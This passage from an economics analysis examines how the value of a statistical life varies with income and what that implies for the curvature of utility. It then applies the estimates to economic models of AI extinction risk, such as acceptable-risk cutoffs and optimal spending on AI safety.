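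Growing concern about safety probably makes the estimates over time too high, and poorly measured income probably makes those between survey respondents too low. If both errors are present, γ lies between the two groups of estimates. Among the studies over time, the American wage series covers the longest period and has the fewest obvious distortions. It would put the upper end of this range at 1.3 to 1.5, or 1.9 with job risk held constant. Log utility falls well within the range. γ could be 2 only if the highest American estimate is right and almost none of the growth in the VSL came from changing attitudes.

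## Why measured elasticities conflict with the usual curvature of utility

Studies of how the VSL varies with income point to a γ of about 1, or perhaps 1.5 if the American wage series is right. Hall and Jones took their γ of 2 from other fields, and research on financial choices often gives figures far above 2. In the standard model, the income elasticity of the VSL cannot be lower than relative risk aversion, but estimates of that elasticity were only 0.5 to 0.6 when Kaplow set out the conflict in 2005.

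Newer elasticities close to 1 reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Hammitt and colleagues note that estimates of relative risk aversion start at around 1 and that many exceed 5. If γ were 5, the VSL would rise more than 32-fold each time consumption doubled. Even the highest Taiwanese estimate, uncorrected for workers' choice of job, implies a smaller rise.

### Financial caution and the level of the VSL

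Kaplow's puzzle concerns how the VSL changes with income. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) explain in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* that we can infer little about financial risk aversion from the level of the VSL. The VSL is the difference in utility between living and dying, divided by the expected marginal utility of wealth. This formula contains no second derivative, so the curvature of utility at a person's current wealth does not enter it directly.

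Whether more risk-averse people have a higher VSL depends on what else differs between them. Suppose that bequests have no value and that life with no wealth is as bad as death. If two people have the same wealth, and their utility functions agree at zero wealth and at their current wealth, the more risk-averse one has the higher VSL because an extra dollar adds less to that person's utility. For example, the VSL is twice as high when utility equals the square root of wealth as when it is proportional to wealth.

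Economists who fit the intercept to today's VSL instead hold the VSL fixed as γ varies. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt show that the more risk-averse person would then pay less to remove a substantial risk. In a one-period version of Jones's calibration, someone facing a 10 percent chance of death would give up 45 percent of consumption to remove it with log utility, 37.5 percent with γ = 2 and 33 percent with γ = 3. Reliable answers to questions about large risks could therefore help identify γ among people with the same income.

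### Saving and asset prices

In the function Hall and Jones use, γ also determines how people spread consumption over time. If the return on savings rises by one percentage point, planned consumption growth rises by 1/γ points, where 1/γ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, treat an elasticity below 1 as the relevant case in most research and set it to 0.5, a common choice that corresponds to a γ of 2.

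The best support for Hall and Jones's value therefore comes from saving behavior, but this evidence is informative about the VSL only if the same parameter governs decisions about survival.

Asset prices do not uniquely support a γ of 2 either. Bommier and colleagues assume that stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than safe bonds on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7 percent. Under the textbook rule for someone who has only financial wealth, the best share to hold in stocks is the extra return divided by the product of γ and the variance, or 1.62/γ. With γ = 2, that is 81 percent of wealth. Someone who follows the rule and holds 30 percent in stocks has a γ of 5.4.

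Only half of 65-year-olds own stocks. To match this, the standard version of Bommier and colleagues' model, with γ = 2, requires a one-off cost of entering the stock market equal to 175 percent of average annual earnings. Either people are much more averse to financial risk than γ = 2 implies, or something other than the curvature of utility keeps many of them out of the market.

### The bound from labour supply

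Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, infers γ from how people respond to higher wages. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent and a person with no other income works the same hours. An hour's pay now buys 1 percent more, but the person's consumption is also 1 percent higher, so an extra unit of consumption adds γ percent less utility. The reward for an hour's work, measured in utility, therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ = 2, the reward falls by 1 percent, so the person should work less.

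In practice, people do not cut their hours sharply when wages rise. Chetty uses 33 sets of published estimates, covering groups such as men of prime working age, married women, retired people and low-income families. If hours of work do not affect how much people value consumption, these estimates imply an average γ of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. Only three are above 1.25. The study Chetty considers perhaps the most convincing uses British tax reforms and implies a γ of 0.93.

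Chetty then examines how far two complications could raise γ.

- **Income from capital.** A wage rise increases total income by a smaller percentage if people also have other income. Capital income in the United States is about half of labour income, so hours that stay constant as wages rise imply a γ of 1.5 instead of 1.
- **A link between work and consumption.** If working makes consumption more valuable, people may keep working as wages rise even though γ is high. Consumption should then drop when people stop working. Studies find drops of less than 10 percent after job loss, about 11 percent after long-term disability and less than 15 percent at retirement. Taking 15 percent as the limit raises the average γ from 0.71 to 0.97, and raises the 1.5 for constant hours to 1.94.

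Working hours have fallen over the past century as wages have risen. If work and consumption are not linked, the largest fall in hours consistent with the long-run evidence gives a γ of 2. Combining that fall with the 15 percent limit would give about 2.6, which is a worst case rather than an estimate.

Chetty's central estimate of γ from labour supply is 1, with an upper bound of 2, so labour supply does not support Hall and Jones's choice as a central value. Comparisons between countries also imply a γ close to 1. Chetty concludes that something other than diminishing marginal utility must cause most of the high risk aversion found in financial studies. If so, those studies do not measure the γ that determines how the VSL changes with income.

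### Calibrations with lower curvature

Other economists have valued longevity with the same kind of function and a lower γ. Murphy and Topel's examples use values close to 1. Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares used 0.8 in a 2005 study that added the value of longer lives to comparisons of living standards between countries. They also relied on research about saving, but took from it an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1.25, whereas γ = 2 implies 0.5. Their value-of-life ratio v was about 2.9, which gives an income elasticity of 1.15.

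In Jones's calibration, with v at 6, a γ of 0.8 requires an intercept of 1 and gives an elasticity of 0.97. Flow utility is then positive at every level of consumption, so the function never implies that very poor people would be better off dead. But this calibration cannot explain the rise in the health share. If consumption doubled and the production elasticity stayed the same, v would fall from 6 to 5.9 and the optimal share from 15.4 to 15.1 percent.

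A γ near 1 removes most of the conflict with the VSL estimates. Economists who want to keep a higher γ for saving or financial risk have to change the model or explain why the measured elasticities are too low.

### When people can change their hours

The standard formula holds hours of work fixed. *Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income* (Evans and Smith, 2009) lets people change how much they work after an income shock, such as an unexpected medical bill. That response affects both their risk aversion and the income elasticity of the VSL. As Hammitt and colleagues describe the result, the elasticity can then be lower than risk aversion, especially if work and consumption are strongly linked.

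The formula needs two new terms. Let λ be the percentage change in hours that accompanies a one percent rise in consumption, and let κ be the percentage by which one percent more work raises the marginal utility of consumption. For someone who consumes what he or she earns and chooses hours freely,

ε = γ − κλ + (1 − λ)/v.

If hours rise with consumption, the extra work makes the year less enjoyable and, when κ is positive, makes consumption more valuable. Both effects lower ε. Chetty's 15 percent limit implies that κ is at most 0.3 when γ is 2. With v at 6, ε then falls below γ if hours rise by more than about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption.

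Explaining the international estimates would require hours to respond much more strongly to consumption. With γ = 2, the elasticity would be 1.1 only if hours rose by 2.3 percent for each one percent rise in consumption. Over the past century, hours fell while consumption rose, so λ was negative and the elasticity should have been slightly above 2.17. Flexible hours therefore cannot reconcile γ = 2 with low elasticities over long periods of growth.

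They also make the financial evidence harder to explain. Chetty shows that people who can work more after a loss are less averse to gambles over wealth than γ alone would imply. A person who is very cautious with money despite having this option must have an even higher γ.

Evans and Smith's model may be more useful for short-term shocks. They use a survey of older Americans to study whether people leave work when their spouse becomes ill, and whether a mortgage limits that choice. If people's ability to adjust their working hours explains the low elasticities, retired people, who cannot easily do this, should have a higher elasticity than workers with similar finances.

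### Separating risk from time

In the original function, γ describes both aversion to risk and reluctance to shift consumption between years. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) estimated curvature from hypothetical choices about risk, time and altruism, and found that how quickly marginal utility falls depends on the kind of choice. This is a reason to doubt that a value of γ taken from saving or investment also applies to decisions about survival.

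Recursive preferences allow the two attitudes to differ. They define utility this year as a combination of current consumption and the uncertain utility of the years ahead. In the version that Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed, one parameter, σ, measures reluctance to shift consumption over time, and another, R, measures risk aversion. Ignoring risks other than death, utility is

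U(t) = [(1−β)·c^(1−σ) + β·(π·U(t+1)^(1−R))^((1−σ)/(1−R))]^(1/(1−σ)),

where π is the chance of surviving to next year and β is the weight on the future.

Bommier and colleagues explain that household finance researchers usually set R above 1. At those values, a higher chance of survival lowers utility in this formula, so people would rather die. The problem is easy to miss because those researchers take death rates as given and seldom ask what people would pay for safety. Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll, who used this framework to study the value of life in 2017, set R below 1.

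With R below 1, the formula implies an income elasticity of exactly 1 for any σ. Doubling consumption in every year doubles lifetime utility, and therefore the utility gained from a higher chance of survival. The utility gained from one more dollar stays the same, so the VSL doubles. A σ of 2, the usual value inferred from saving, is therefore compatible with an elasticity near 1 across countries.

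But it replaces Hall and Jones's function rather than fixing it. The formula has no intercept, and v does not change when everyone's consumption grows by the same proportion, so income growth would not raise the health share unless medicine became more productive. The required R, which is below 1, also conflicts with the financial studies that led to Kaplow's puzzle.

Bommier and colleagues identify another problem, which arises when σ is above 1. Suppose someone has a fixed amount of money and may live for one period or two. Without interest or discounting, the person should never save more than half, since half is right even for someone certain to survive. But with σ = 2 and R = 0.5, the formula gives a saving rate of 91 percent when the chance of survival is 10 percent. Córdoba and Ripoll avoid unrealistic saving by adding a measure of health that declines with age. According to Bommier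 and colleagues, this implies that better health makes people worse off.

Bommier and colleagues propose risk-sensitive preferences instead. These keep an intercept, so they can match any VSL, and have a separate parameter for aversion to risk in lifetime utility. A one percent rise in consumption in every year raises the utility gain from survival and lowers the marginal utility of consumption by σ percent. The income elasticity therefore exceeds σ, however risk-averse the person is.

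That resolves Kaplow's puzzle for financial risk, since high risk aversion no longer requires an equally high elasticity, but the conflict with saving remains. Bommier and colleagues set σ to 2 in their calibration, so the elasticity is still above 2. An elasticity near 1 would require σ below 1.

Choices about length of life could help determine which form is right. Suppose a 65-year-old is offered an operation that carries a 5 percent risk of immediate death but otherwise extends life. In Bommier and colleagues' calibration, the patient accepts only if life expectancy, after allowing for that risk, rises by at least 12 months. Without the extra risk aversion, the required gain is four months.

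Annuities provide evidence from actual behaviour. An annuity pays an income for as long as its owner lives, so a buyer who dies early loses most of the money. Only about 5 percent of single American retirees own one. Risk-sensitive preferences can explain this if sellers charge 10 percent more than the actuarially fair price, while the standard model requires a 23 percent mark-up. But bequests and distrust of insurers also affect demand, and the comparison provides little evidence about how the VSL changes with income.

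### Habits and comparison with others

People may judge their consumption against what they are used to or what their neighbours have. One way to represent this is with flow utility u(c/h^α), where c is a person's own consumption, h is the standard of comparison and α measures how much that standard matters. Only own consumption matters when α is 0, and only its ratio to h matters when α is 1.

Someone who becomes richer while h stays the same has the usual elasticity, γ + 1/v. When a whole society becomes richer, h rises with consumption, and the elasticity becomes

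ε = α + (1 − α)(γ + 1/v).

With γ = 2, v = 6 and α = 0.5, the elasticity falls from 2.17 to 1.58, which is within Costa and Kahn's range for American wages. Matching the elasticity of 1.1 from comparisons between countries would require an α of 0.91, and growth would then lose more than nine-tenths of its effect on consumption relative to the standard.

This explanation keeps γ = 2 for individuals but weakens Hall and Jones's prediction for society. With α = 0.5, doubling consumption would raise the optimal health share from 15.4 to 21 percent instead of 28 percent, assuming a constant production elasticity. With α = 0.91, the share would hardly rise.

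Comparison with neighbours also implies that the elasticity should be higher between rich and poor people in one society than over time. But surveys taken at one date mostly give elasticities below 1, and the American estimate across wage levels is about 1.4, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 over time. Comparison with neighbours can therefore explain the pattern only if something else lowers the estimates at a single date.

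If habits instead depend on a person's own past, comparisons between long-term rich and poor people would also give a low elasticity, because the rich are used to being rich. The VSL would rise most just after an unexpected increase in income and then fall back. Repeated surveys of lottery winners and similar non-winners could test this.

Habits may also make curvature look higher in the short run. If utility depends on consumption above a habitual level, and that level is half of current consumption, an underlying γ of 1 looks like 2 when consumption suddenly changes. The lower value applies to long-run growth, once habits have adjusted. This could explain why financial studies find more curvature than comparisons between countries, but it means a growth model should use a γ of 1.

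Chetty reports that Karen Dynan found no sign of habits in household data, while studies of the whole economy do find them. Chetty also points out that habits can reconcile labour supply with a low willingness to shift consumption over time, but do not loosen the bound on risk aversion.

### Errors in measured income

Errors in reported income lower the elasticities estimated within surveys, so they could explain low estimates without any change to the utility function. But to reconcile the estimates with γ = 2, which implies a true elasticity of 2.17, these errors would usually have to account for well over half of the variation in reported log income. The share would be 82 percent for a survey estimate of 0.4 and 91 percent for an estimate of 0.2. It would be 66 percent for 0.74, the highest estimate within a Czech survey, and 35 percent for the American estimate of 1.4 across wage levels.

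Comparisons between countries are less vulnerable to this problem, because random differences between participants' incomes and the national average make the estimate less precise without lowering it.

Researchers could check for errors in reported income by averaging each person's income over several years or comparing survey answers with tax records. If the elasticity rose to about 1.2 with better data, that would support log utility, while an elasticity above 2 would support Hall and Jones's calibration.

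### Which comparison would settle it

The table gives predictions for comparisons of individuals and comparisons of national averages, with v at 6. In the rows with income errors, half of the variation in individuals' reported incomes is noise. This noise halves the elasticity between individuals but does not affect national averages.

| Explanation | Richer and poorer people in one society | Whole societies at different incomes |
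|---|---|---|
| Original function, γ = 2 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| The same, with income errors | 1.08 | 2.17 |
| γ = 2, comparison with neighbours (α = 0.5) | 2.17 | 1.58 |
| The same, with income errors | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Recursive preferences with R below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk-sensitive preferences, σ = 2 | above 2 | above 2 |
| Original function, log utility | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| The same, with income errors | 0.58 | 1.17 |
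| Most estimates | 0.1 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

Log utility with income errors fits the Czech surveys and the comparisons between countries, and it agrees with Chetty's central estimate. But it predicts too little growth in the American VSL unless attitudes to safety also changed. A γ of 2 with both income errors and comparison with neighbours fits the American series better but overpredicts differences between countries.

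The most informative evidence would come from people whose incomes rose permanently while their neighbours' incomes did not. Under log utility, their VSL should rise about as fast as it does when a whole society grows richer by the same percentage. It should rise much faster than that if γ is 2 and the elasticities between countries are low because people compare their incomes with their neighbours'.

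## What the evidence implies for models of AI risk

Economists use the same utility function to compare the growth that AI could bring with the chance that it causes human extinction. They usually set γ to 1.5 or 2, above the value of about 1 that most VSL studies imply. In some of these models, that difference reverses the recommendation.

### The extinction-risk cutoff

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The article is the journal version of the 2023 working paper that put the value-of-life ratio v at 6. In the working paper, adopting AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The extinction-risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest such risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare.

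Welfare is the sum of flow utility over all future years, and each year counts for less than the one before. The rate at which this weight falls, r, is 2 percent a year. It combines a mortality rate of 1 percent with a discount rate, net of births, of 1 percent. If consumption is 1 today and grows at rate g, welfare is

W(g) = ū/r + 1/((1−γ)·(r + (γ−1)g)).

Extinction gives a welfare of zero. Adoption therefore pays if (1−δ)·W(10%) is greater than W(2%), and the cutoff is

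δ* = 1 − W(2%)/W(10%).

With γ = 2, the intercept ū is 7 and the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. The second term is −25 without AI and −8.3 with it, so AI raises welfare from 325 to 341.7. Growth five times as fast makes the future only 5 percent better, and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Jones reports this cutoff, as well as 35 percent for γ = 1.01 and 1.9 percent for γ = 3.

The cutoff is low when γ is 2 because flow utility is already 6 and cannot exceed 7. Even if AI made consumption infinite on the first day, which Jones calls a singularity, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1 percent. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

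### Cutoffs for measured elasticities

The same formula gives a cutoff for any measured income elasticity of the VSL. For an elasticity ε of 1, the steps are as follows.

1. The implied γ is 0.83 and the intercept is zero, so flow utility grows one-sixth as fast as consumption from its present level of 6.
2. Without AI, utility grows 0.33 percent a year, and welfare is 6/(0.02 − 0.0033), or 360.
3. With AI, utility grows 1.67 percent a year, and welfare is 6/(0.02 − 0.0167), or 1,800.
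4. The cutoff is 1 − 360/1,800, or 80 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The rows for γ = 2 and γ = 3 reproduce Jones's results, and the others are new calculations from Jones's model. In the last column, AI also cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year.

| Elasticity ε | Implied γ | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, infinite consumption | Cutoff, 10% growth and half the mortality |
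|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.11 | 0.94 | 46% | 100% | 68% |
| 1.17 | 1 (log) | 36% | 100% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% | 25% | 37% |
| 1.55 | 1.38 | 13% | 22% | 36% |
| 2.17 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3.17 | 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

A cutoff of 100 percent means that the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 100 percent when ε is below about 0.97, because γ is then below 0.8 and utility grows faster than the 2 percent rate at which its weight falls. Welfare with AI is then infinite, so even a tiny chance of survival makes expected welfare infinite.

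The OECD's central estimate of 1.11 gives a cutoff of 46 percent, and its confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.55 gives cutoffs from 100 down to 13 percent. Averaging over the interval doesn't produce a useful cutoff, because any weight on a γ below 0.8 makes expected welfare with AI infinite. The American wage series, with elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7, gives cutoffs of 10 to 14 percent.

The curvature of utility matters less if AI also lengthens lives. Halving mortality raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent, since each extra year of life adds its full utility. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as having the same units. A planner who expects large medical benefits from AI would therefore accept considerable risk even at a high γ.

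The level of the VSL also affects the cutoff, although it hardly affects the implied γ. If v is 12 instead of 6, the cutoff falls from 80 to 36 percent for an elasticity of 1, and from 14 to 7 percent for an elasticity of 1.5. If v is 3, the cutoff for an elasticity of 1.5 rises to 33 percent.

Lowering the discount rate r from 2 to 1 percent can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on the curvature of utility, because it gives more weight both to the people who would be lost and to the riches that AI would bring. The riches matter more with log utility, so the cutoff rises to 50 percent, but the lost lives matter more with γ = 2, so it falls to 3.5 percent.

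### When society can stop

Jones also has a simpler model in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should stop when v reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, because the expected loss of 1 percent of the value of life then equals the gain of 10 percent of consumption.

With log utility, v rises so slowly that society should continue using AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it should stop after 11 years, when consumption has tripled and the total risk has reached 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1, v stays at 6 forever, so society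 should never stop, although extinction eventually becomes certain.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the stopping point is a v of 5. Today's v is already above that, so society should not start if ε is 1 or more. In this case the decision depends on the level of the VSL, not on the exact elasticity.

The elasticity also determines how much rich and poor people should disagree about acceptable extinction risk. With γ = 2, v is 2.5 at half the American average and 13 at twice the average. For 10 percent growth, the poorer person would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent, and the richer person up to 0.8 percent. With log utility, the limits are 1.9 and 1.5 percent. If the elasticity is 1, the limit is the same for everyone.

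### Consumption far beyond today's incomes

The high cutoffs do not justify taking a large risk of human extinction. Researchers have measured the VSL among people with today's incomes, but the cutoff depends mainly on the value of consumption far above today's level. With growth of 10 percent a year, average American consumption would reach 100 times its current level in 46 years. When ε is 1, more than a third of welfare with AI comes from the period after year 300, when consumption would be over 10 trillion times as high as now. Wage studies and surveys provide no evidence about what such an increase would be worth.

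The cutoff can be much lower if the fast growth ends earlier. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent for 50 years, which multiplies consumption by about 150, and that growth then returns to 2 percent. The cutoff drops from 80 to 38 percent for an elasticity of 1, and from 36 to 27 percent for log utility. With γ = 2 it stays at 4.9 percent, because utility is close to its limit before the 50 years are over.

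The data cannot tell us whether utility has such a limit. Consider two utility functions, with consumption again equal to 1 today:

- The first is log utility, 6 + log c, at every level of consumption.
- The second is identical up to c = 2, but above that level it is 7.69 − 2/c, which has a curvature of 2.

The two functions give the same utility and marginal utility for consumption up to twice today's American average. Everyone in that range therefore has the same VSL under either function, and today's elasticity is 1.17 under both. Above that range, the first function rises without limit and gives a cutoff of 36 percent, while the second never exceeds 7.69 and gives a cutoff of 8 percent.

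The next table shows how the cutoff changes if curvature rises to 2 at various levels of consumption.

| Consumption at which curvature rises to 2 | Cutoff if ε is 1 today | Cutoff if ε is 1.17 today |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 36% |
| 100 times today's | 35% | 25% |
| 10 times today's | 21% | 17% |
| Twice today's | 9% | 8% |

A low cutoff also depends on extrapolating the curvature of utility to consumption levels above today's. If γ is 2 up to twice today's consumption and utility is logarithmic above that, today's elasticity is still 2.17, as under Hall and Jones's preferred curvature, but the cutoff is 23 percent instead of 4.9 percent. Even a perfect measurement of the elasticity among people alive today would therefore leave a wide range of possible cutoffs.

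An income elasticity near 1 undermines one argument for a cutoff of about 5 percent, namely that a γ of 2 fits both today's choices and those of a vastly richer society. It does not support a cutoff of 80 percent, because that figure assumes today's curvature holds at consumption levels nobody has experienced.

Other reasons for caution are unrelated to curvature. Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider the two different, which could lower the cutoffs. The model also omits the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. If waiting ten years would halve the risk, a planner might prefer to wait even when the current risk is below the cutoff.

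### Is an unappealing conclusion evidence about γ?

Jones says that accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption "strikes me as unappealing", and adds that this fits economists' usual focus on γ above 1. One could treat this reaction as a stated preference about a very unusual gamble. Economists learn about utility functions by asking which gambles people would refuse, and a theory has a problem if it recommends a choice almost everyone would reject.

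Taken this way, the reaction also rules out some values of γ above 1. With γ = 1.01, the planner would still accept a 93 percent chance of extinction for infinite consumption, and few people would find that gamble much more attractive. If curvature is constant and v is 6, refusing a 10 percent chance requires a γ of at least 1.8, and refusing a 1 percent chance requires a γ of about 4.5. A γ of 4.5 implies a far higher income elasticity than most VSL studies find.

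That conflict disappears if curvature can change with consumption. With the second function above, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 12 percent, although the elasticity today is 1.17. Disliking the gamble is therefore evidence that utility has an upper limit, or nearly has one. It is only weak evidence about γ at current incomes, which is the value that affects people's decisions about health care and dangerous jobs.

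The reaction is also weak evidence about the limit, because people could refuse the gamble for other reasons even if their utility from consumption had no limit. They may not believe infinite consumption is possible, or may be unable to imagine what it would add to their lives. They may also object to the loss of future generations, or to anyone imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it.

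### Richer societies and the demand for safety

Other models concern how much effort a society should put into safety as it grows. In Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), researchers choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As the economy grows, fewer deaths remain to prevent, but each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. If the value of life rises faster than the number of preventable deaths falls, a growing share of research should go to safety.

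The condition for this is γ > 1 + β, where β is the percentage fall in mortality from one percent more spending on life-saving goods. Jones estimates an upper bound for β from US data for 1960 to 2007, when age-adjusted mortality fell 1.2 percent a year and real health spending rose 4.1 percent a year. Attributing the whole decline to spending gives a β of 0.29, so a γ above about 1.3 is enough. At today's v, that threshold corresponds to an income elasticity of about 1.46.

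The OECD's central estimates are below this threshold, and the American wage series is slightly above it. If γ is between 1 and 1.3, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, but deaths decline faster than that value rises, so the share of research devoted to saving lives should fall. If γ is between 1.5 and 2, that share should rise, and Jones calculates that consumption should eventually grow at 33 to 79 percent of the rate the economy could achieve.

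As evidence on γ, Jones cites the same American and Taiwanese wage studies as Hall and Jones, and the studies have the same weaknesses here. Jones also finds that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007. A high γ predicts such a rise, but Jones acknowledges that research may have followed health spending, which could have risen for other reasons.

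A demand for safety does not always mean that slower growth is better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth in Jones's richer model is less valuable than safety and competes with it for researchers, but is not itself harmful.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely. In their model, new technology raises both potential consumption and the annual risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization. A planner can reduce the risk by giving up some consumption. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing, so the risk rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, an extra unit of consumption matters little compared with survival, and the planner sacrifices enough to bring the risk down.

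Survival over the very long run requires the annual risk to fall quickly enough that the total risk over all future years is finite. The result depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the annual risk eventually falls at a constant percentage rate, and civilization has a chance of surviving forever.
- If γ is exactly 1, the annual risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.
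- If γ is below 1, the annual risk settles at a positive level, and a catastrophe is again certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and a v of 4 today, which implies an income elasticity of the value of a statistical life of 1.75. In the simulation, the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. Under their formula, the annual risk falls 0.4 percent a year in the long run. With γ = 1.1 and everything else unchanged, it would fall only 0.1 percent a year, so society would spend much longer at dangerous levels of risk.

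Survival in this model depends on the curvature of utility as consumption grows without limit. If utility levels off at high consumption, a future society could still buy enough safety, even if γ is below 1 at current incomes. An elasticity of 1 today therefore does not show that humanity is doomed, and for the same reason it does not justify an 80 percent gamble in the other model.

In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stopping technological progress carries no risk. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves society exposed to it, while faster growth can speed up the arrival of technical solutions and the wealth to pay for them. The objection applies to Jones's cutoffs, which are calculated as if a world without AI had no extinction risk. Including a risk that AI helped to remove would raise the cutoffs.

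### Spending to reduce the risk

The elasticity matters much less if society is going to develop AI anyway and only has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for the share of income, s, that should go to reducing the risk:

s/(1−s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life ÷ consumption).

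Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The formula has the same structure as the one for the optimal health share, with AI safety in place of medicine, but the value of life comes directly from today's VSL. With a VSL of $10 million and annual consumption of $56,000 per person, a remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, regardless of γ.

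In Jones's baseline, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years. The share falls to 8.3 percent with a VSL of $5 million and rises to 20.2 percent with a VSL of $15 million.

Jones sets γ to 2 (and calls it θ) without citing a source or trying other values. γ affects the calculation only through the utility lost by giving up consumption. Giving up 15.8 percent of consumption raises marginal utility, and raises it more when γ is higher. Solving Jones's equation with other values gives an optimal share of 18.4 percent for γ = 0.83, 18.0 percent for log utility and 14.2 percent for γ = 3. Changing the elasticity from 1 to 3.17 therefore has about half the effect of halving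 the VSL.

The VSL of $3 million in Hall and Jones's baseline was about 120 times consumption. Using that ratio in the AI model lowers the optimal share from 15.8 to about 11 percent. Uncertainty about the level of the VSL therefore affects the optimal share more than the dispute over its growth does.

Jones also runs 10 million simulations that hold γ fixed and vary the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the time available and the VSL, which ranges from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, society should spend nothing, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

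The elasticity would matter more if the calculation included the growth that AI might bring. Jones leaves these gains out of the baseline value of life to be conservative. In the adoption model, a future with 10 percent growth is 1.14 times as valuable as one with constant consumption when γ = 2, 1.8 times with log utility and 6 times with an elasticity of 1. A low γ therefore makes society more willing to accept the risk of AI when the alternative is no AI. It also makes society more willing to spend on safety once AI is coming, because it raises the value of the richer future that the spending protects.

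### The curvature in recent models

Recent AI-risk models take γ from research on saving, financial risk or labour supply, when they give a source. The table shows the values of γ that three of them use and the income elasticity of the VSL that each baseline implies today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state their v, and the other figures for v and ε are calculated from each model's other assumptions. For Jones, v is 180 divided by 40 remaining years.

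| Model | Baseline γ | Sources for γ | v today | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) | 1.5 | Hall, Lucas, Chetty | 4 | 1.75 |
| Jones (2025) | 2 | none given | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Growiec and Prettner (2025) | 1.5 | Hall, Chetty, Guvenen | about 430 | 1.5 |

Chetty's labour-supply study only partly supports a γ of 1.5, because its central estimate is 1. None of the three models uses the income elasticity of the VSL to choose γ.

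Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, test several values of γ. They calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent. The planner would accept a risk of 45 percent with log utility, 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. With γ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to shift consumption over time may not reveal how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

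The very low cutoffs come mostly from the intercept. Growiec and Prettner choose it so that utility is zero at a minimum level of consumption, rather than matching it to a VSL. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, that is a VSL of nearly $700 million, compared with the $10 million or so that US agencies use.

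The cutoff rises from 0.28 percent to 16 percent if v is set to 6 and Growiec and Prettner's γ of 1.5 and growth and discount rates stay the same. With γ = 2, it rises from about 0.001 percent to 8 percent. They attribute their planner's caution to a realistic degree of risk aversion, but the same risk aversion gives a cutoff more than 50 times as high once the utility function matches what people pay for their own safety.
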